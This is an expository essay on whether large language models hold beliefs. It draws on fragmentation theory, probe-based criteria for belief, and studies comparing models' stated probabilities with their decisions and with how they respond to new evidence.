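Lewis suggested in 1982 that someone can hold conflicting beliefs if their mind consists of fragments that are each coherent but guide behaviour in different situations. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a similar idea in 1984. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a fragmented mind with an "access table", which lists the information available for each task.

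In one example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't produce the name. If we said he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we would wrongly expect him to answer both questions, and if we said he doesn't, we would wrongly expect him to answer neither. A phone book sorted by name has a similar limit, because it contains every number but is almost useless for looking up the owner of a given number.

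Fragments can also contradict each other. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness picks beardless men and helps draw a bearded one. It would be wrong to call either witness 50% confident that the criminal had a beard, because both act without hesitation. Both are confused, but an access table also distinguishes them, because it pairs each task with the answer the witness gives.

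The same applies to Dragonevskiy's example of a model that assigns a claim 80% probability when the question is worded formally and 20% when it is worded informally. The average, 50%, does not predict either answer.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, replace each row's information with a coherent set of credences. The rational choice in any situation is the one with the highest expected utility according to that situation's credences. Letting credences vary by situation also solves a problem about logic. Rational people should respect obvious entailments, and a long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so someone with a single set of credences who was 90% sure of the first line would have to be at least 90% sure of the last, however surprising it was.

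With several sets, she has to respect only the steps close to what she is thinking about. She reaches the theorem by moving her attention along the proof. A model that reasons in writing may do something similar, since each line it writes changes the conditions under which it produces the next.

### When fragmentation explains an inconsistency

Adding rows to the table can make the theory fit any inconsistency. If a model gives different answers to two prompts, the table can list the prompts as separate conditions. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger, which several critics have raised. They want conditions narrow enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically.

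The fewer credences a table needs to predict a model's answers, the more it explains. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in 16 wordings each, giving 1,600 answers. A table with one row contains 100 credences. If the wordings fall into two groups that anyone can recognize, such as formal and informal, a table with two rows contains 200 credences and can still predict the answer to a new formal wording. A table with 16 rows contains 1,600 credences, one for each answer, and predicts nothing. Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case predicted most of the answers in 16 wordings, so a single row was nearly enough for the most capable models.

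Li and colleagues gave models information about a coin, either as a written-out series of flips or as a source's statement of the probability of heads. The models then either continued the series or estimated how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. The table shows how closely the answers of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the information, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

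| Task | 64 flips written out | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the series | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Estimate the next 100 tosses | 0.32 at most | 0.5 at least |

(The figures in the second row are limits for the three smallest models together.)

The model could use the flips mainly to continue the series and the statement mainly to make an estimate, much as Jack could use the name but not the apartment number. This pattern also suggests that converting the information into the form the task needs would help. When another small model, Qwen3-8B, first counted the heads in writing, its estimates followed the flips almost completely, at 0.96. When it was told to assume a certain probability and then wrote out sixteen flips of a coin, its continuations followed the instruction at 0.93, up from 0.10.

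The success of this remedy raises a doubt about whether "fragment" is the right word. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes having several belief states from having trouble processing what one represents. Here, all the flips were in the prompt and the model only had to count them, which looks more like a processing problem. Elga and Rayo's tables are compatible with either, because they describe which information someone can use without specifying the mechanism.

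In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragmentation is still too crude. A poor chess player who walks into a two-move checkmate knows how every piece moves, and could combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight. The fragmentation models Schwarz knows of don't account for this. He thinks the difficulty is retrieving information in the format a task needs from a store that holds it in many formats.

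Fragmentation also explains little about the stock forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's study. The basic prompts differed only in the event they asked about, yet the answers conflicted. Each row has to be coherent, so the theory would need at least two rows, and only the answers themselves would show which event belonged to which row. The theory does fit the study's finding that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when all 14 events were in one prompt. But that finding would follow from any theory in which a model is more consistent about claims it considers together.

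### Four conditions for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network instead. Economists can learn a person's credence by paying her according to a proper scoring rule, but a model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. However, researchers can read and change every activation in a network. They can also train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from some of these activations whether the network is treating a sentence as true.

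They propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, and each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about claims that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability theory, doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence, and covers combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding it works across subjects.
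- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

None of these is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that its developers selected for accuracy. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had not been tracking truth. Coherence can mislead in a similar way, since a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would be about as consistent across sentences as one that tracks truth.

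A model with limited memory can still meet the accuracy condition, because the condition covers only claims that the model should know. A model that can't tell real ISBNs from fakes, for example, may still have accurate beliefs about capital cities. It would fail the condition if it stored so little that true beliefs no longer helped to explain its performance.

Coherence is harder for a limited system to achieve, especially across combinations of sentences, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sentences. But a system can meet this requirement to a degree. For example, a network can give "A and B" no more credence than "A" without having checked every set of claims for conflicts.

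It is unclear whether limited capacity threatens uniformity, which means marking truth the same way for all subjects, since using one way might even save space. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true from false differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

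Limited computation could also affect how a model uses any beliefs it has. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences. If a model computes whether a complicated claim is true only near its last layer, few layers remain to use the result, unless the model writes something down and continues from there. Marks and Tegmark did not test this inference.

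*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions with probes. Large models distinguished true sentences from false ones well, and shifting their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found consistent directions across subject areas. Coherence was only moderate, the weakest result of the four and the one for which limited capacity is the most plausible cause.

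### Do models act on the chances they state?

Researchers can also test from outside whether a model uses its stated probabilities, by comparing them with its decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it would complete successfully would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

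Every model was overconfident, even after seeing its failures. But their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions as the failures accumulated, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, so its profits rose.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the large change in Sonnet's decisions to risk aversion. This is plausible, since an agent that declines whenever its estimate is below 80% will change its decision when the estimate drops from 85% to 75%. But they inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were testing. Alternatively, the failures may have affected Sonnet's decisions directly, while its stated estimates only partly reflected those failures. "Rational" here means that some reasonable attitude to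 risk fits the choices, which is a weaker claim than that the model acted correctly on a known threshold.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the stricter test by telling each model how costly each mistake was. They split the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

total loss = belief loss + optimization residual

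Belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the true one. The residual is the further increase or decrease in expected loss from taking an action other than the one that would be best if the stated probability were true.

Suppose missing a disease carries a loss of 4 and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 1. Treatment is then better if the probability of disease is above 20%. For a patient whose true probability is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without.

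| Stated probability | Decision | Belief loss | Residual | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Don't treat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Don't treat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Treat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model decides better than its stated probability would suggest. If this happened regularly, its decisions would probably depend on information that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

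In Sun and colleagues' tests, models saw a set of past cases, estimated the probability for a new case, and made decisions about it in separate prompts. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, it often acted against its own stated probability, even when the past cases showed only how common the outcome was.

This doesn't prove that the model had a second, hidden belief. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability directly, it still chose the wrong action in 10% to 13% of cases without reasoning, so some of its errors came from turning a probability into a decision. With reasoning, it reliably chose the right action when given the probability. Sun and colleagues conclude that where a gap remains in the separate prompts, it may mainly reflect a mismatch between what the model states and what it acts on.

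They also trained models with different rewards. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved only the decisions. Rewarding both improved both, although the gains depended on testing the models in the same format as in training. Calibration training such as RLCR could therefore produce a model that states accurate probabilities that have little influence on what it does.

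The two studies conflict partly because they used different standards. Barkan and colleagues allowed each model its own attitude to risk, while Sun and colleagues fixed the costs. Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis study falls in between, since the strongest models' decisions revealed only a little more than their stated probabilities did. Stated probabilities seem to guide decisions fairly well in capable models that reason before answering, and less reliably in models that answer immediately.

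### Equal answers and new evidence

Even a stated probability that matches a model's decisions can leave out part of its belief. If two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. In Li and colleagues' terms, the two 50% beliefs have the same content but different weights.

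They measure weight by adding m new flips and estimating two effects on the final answer: a, the effect of the old proportion of heads, and S, the effect of the new proportion. Then

weight = m × a/S

For an ideal observer with 64 old coin flips and 16 new ones, the old proportion affects the estimate four times as much as the new one, so the old flips have a weight of 64. The models' weights varied widely with how the prompt presented the flips. The researchers also compared written-out flips with summaries that led to the same current estimate. In five of six models, 16 new flips moved the two estimates apart, with one moving 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

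The wording of the question also affected the weight. An ideal observer would give the same proportion whether asked about the next toss or the next 100. In one case, no amount of new evidence shifted a stated probability under one wording, but under the other that probability carried only as much weight as 54 flips.

Li and colleagues also implanted a belief by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's activations. Steering could reproduce the answer that a long series of flips would give. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new flips wiped out the implanted belief, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. The implanted belief in these models had almost none of the resistance to new flips that a belief formed from a long series would have. In a third model, with a different design, the implanted belief survived the new flips.

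This exposes a gap in the four conditions, which describe beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs should change because methods for measuring such changes were undeveloped. Two states could meet all four conditions equally well and still respond differently to new evidence. If a model gives a diagnosis a 70% probability, a doctor deciding whether to order another test would also want to know how much a negative result would change that probability. The simplest way to find out is to give the model a hypothetical result in a fresh chat and ask again.

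### What a report would have to match

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about whether models have beliefs. On one view, a belief is a useful description of behaviour. Bryan Wilder, who worked on the study with 16 wordings, argues that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough that we can use those beliefs to predict what it will do next. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that something has beliefs if treating it as a more or less rational agent predicts its behaviour well. A theorem by Savage makes the idea precise. If someone's preferences are coherent enough, she acts as if she is maximizing expected utility with a particular set of probabilities, and those probabilities are her beliefs.

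Wilder thinks strong models come close enough on simple tasks. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) offers some support. In the study, LLMs chose between pairs of options with graded attributes, and a statistical model of their past choices predicted new ones well. The choices were therefore systematic, though that alone doesn't mean the LLMs can accurately explain them.

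If beliefs are useful descriptions, a model can report one when its stated probability is close to the one an observer would infer from the rest of its behaviour. Whose behaviour counts depends on what the believer is, and Wilder asks whether it is the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. If two personas of one model disagree, they might be two coherent agents or one incoherent agent. A report might then be accurate for one persona and give no information about another.

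Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard. On their view, a reported belief should depend on the same representation inside the network that guides the model's other outputs. If a model used one mechanism to make decisions and another to write percentages, the two might usually agree, and someone observing its behaviour could treat them as one belief. Changing the representation behind the percentages would reveal the difference, because the decisions should also change if they depend on it. Kumaran and colleagues did part of this test when they swapped activations in Gemma and changed its stated confidence. The remaining step is to check whether the same swap changes what the model does.

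Others deny that language models have beliefs at all, arguing in part that the models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and keeping track of the truth helped them to reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might likewise help a model to predict text.

A different objection is that belief implies consciousness. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* makes fun of such disputes in a dialogue where the audience rejects "beliefs", then "subjective distributions", then even "internal states". The speaker answers that what people report as their beliefs also varies with the method of asking and doesn't always explain their decisions. That answers the charge of incoherence well, but not the objection about consciousness, which no test of calibration or coherence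 could settle. One reader pressed that objection in the comments, worried that the word "beliefs" invites people to think of a program as a person.

If models have no beliefs, a stated 70% does not describe the model's state of mind. It can still be useful if it is calibrated, as a weather program's output can be, but the only reason to trust it is then the model's record on similar questions. The other two views give another reason to trust the number on a new question, provided that the model's stated numbers on earlier questions matched its decisions or the representation behind them.
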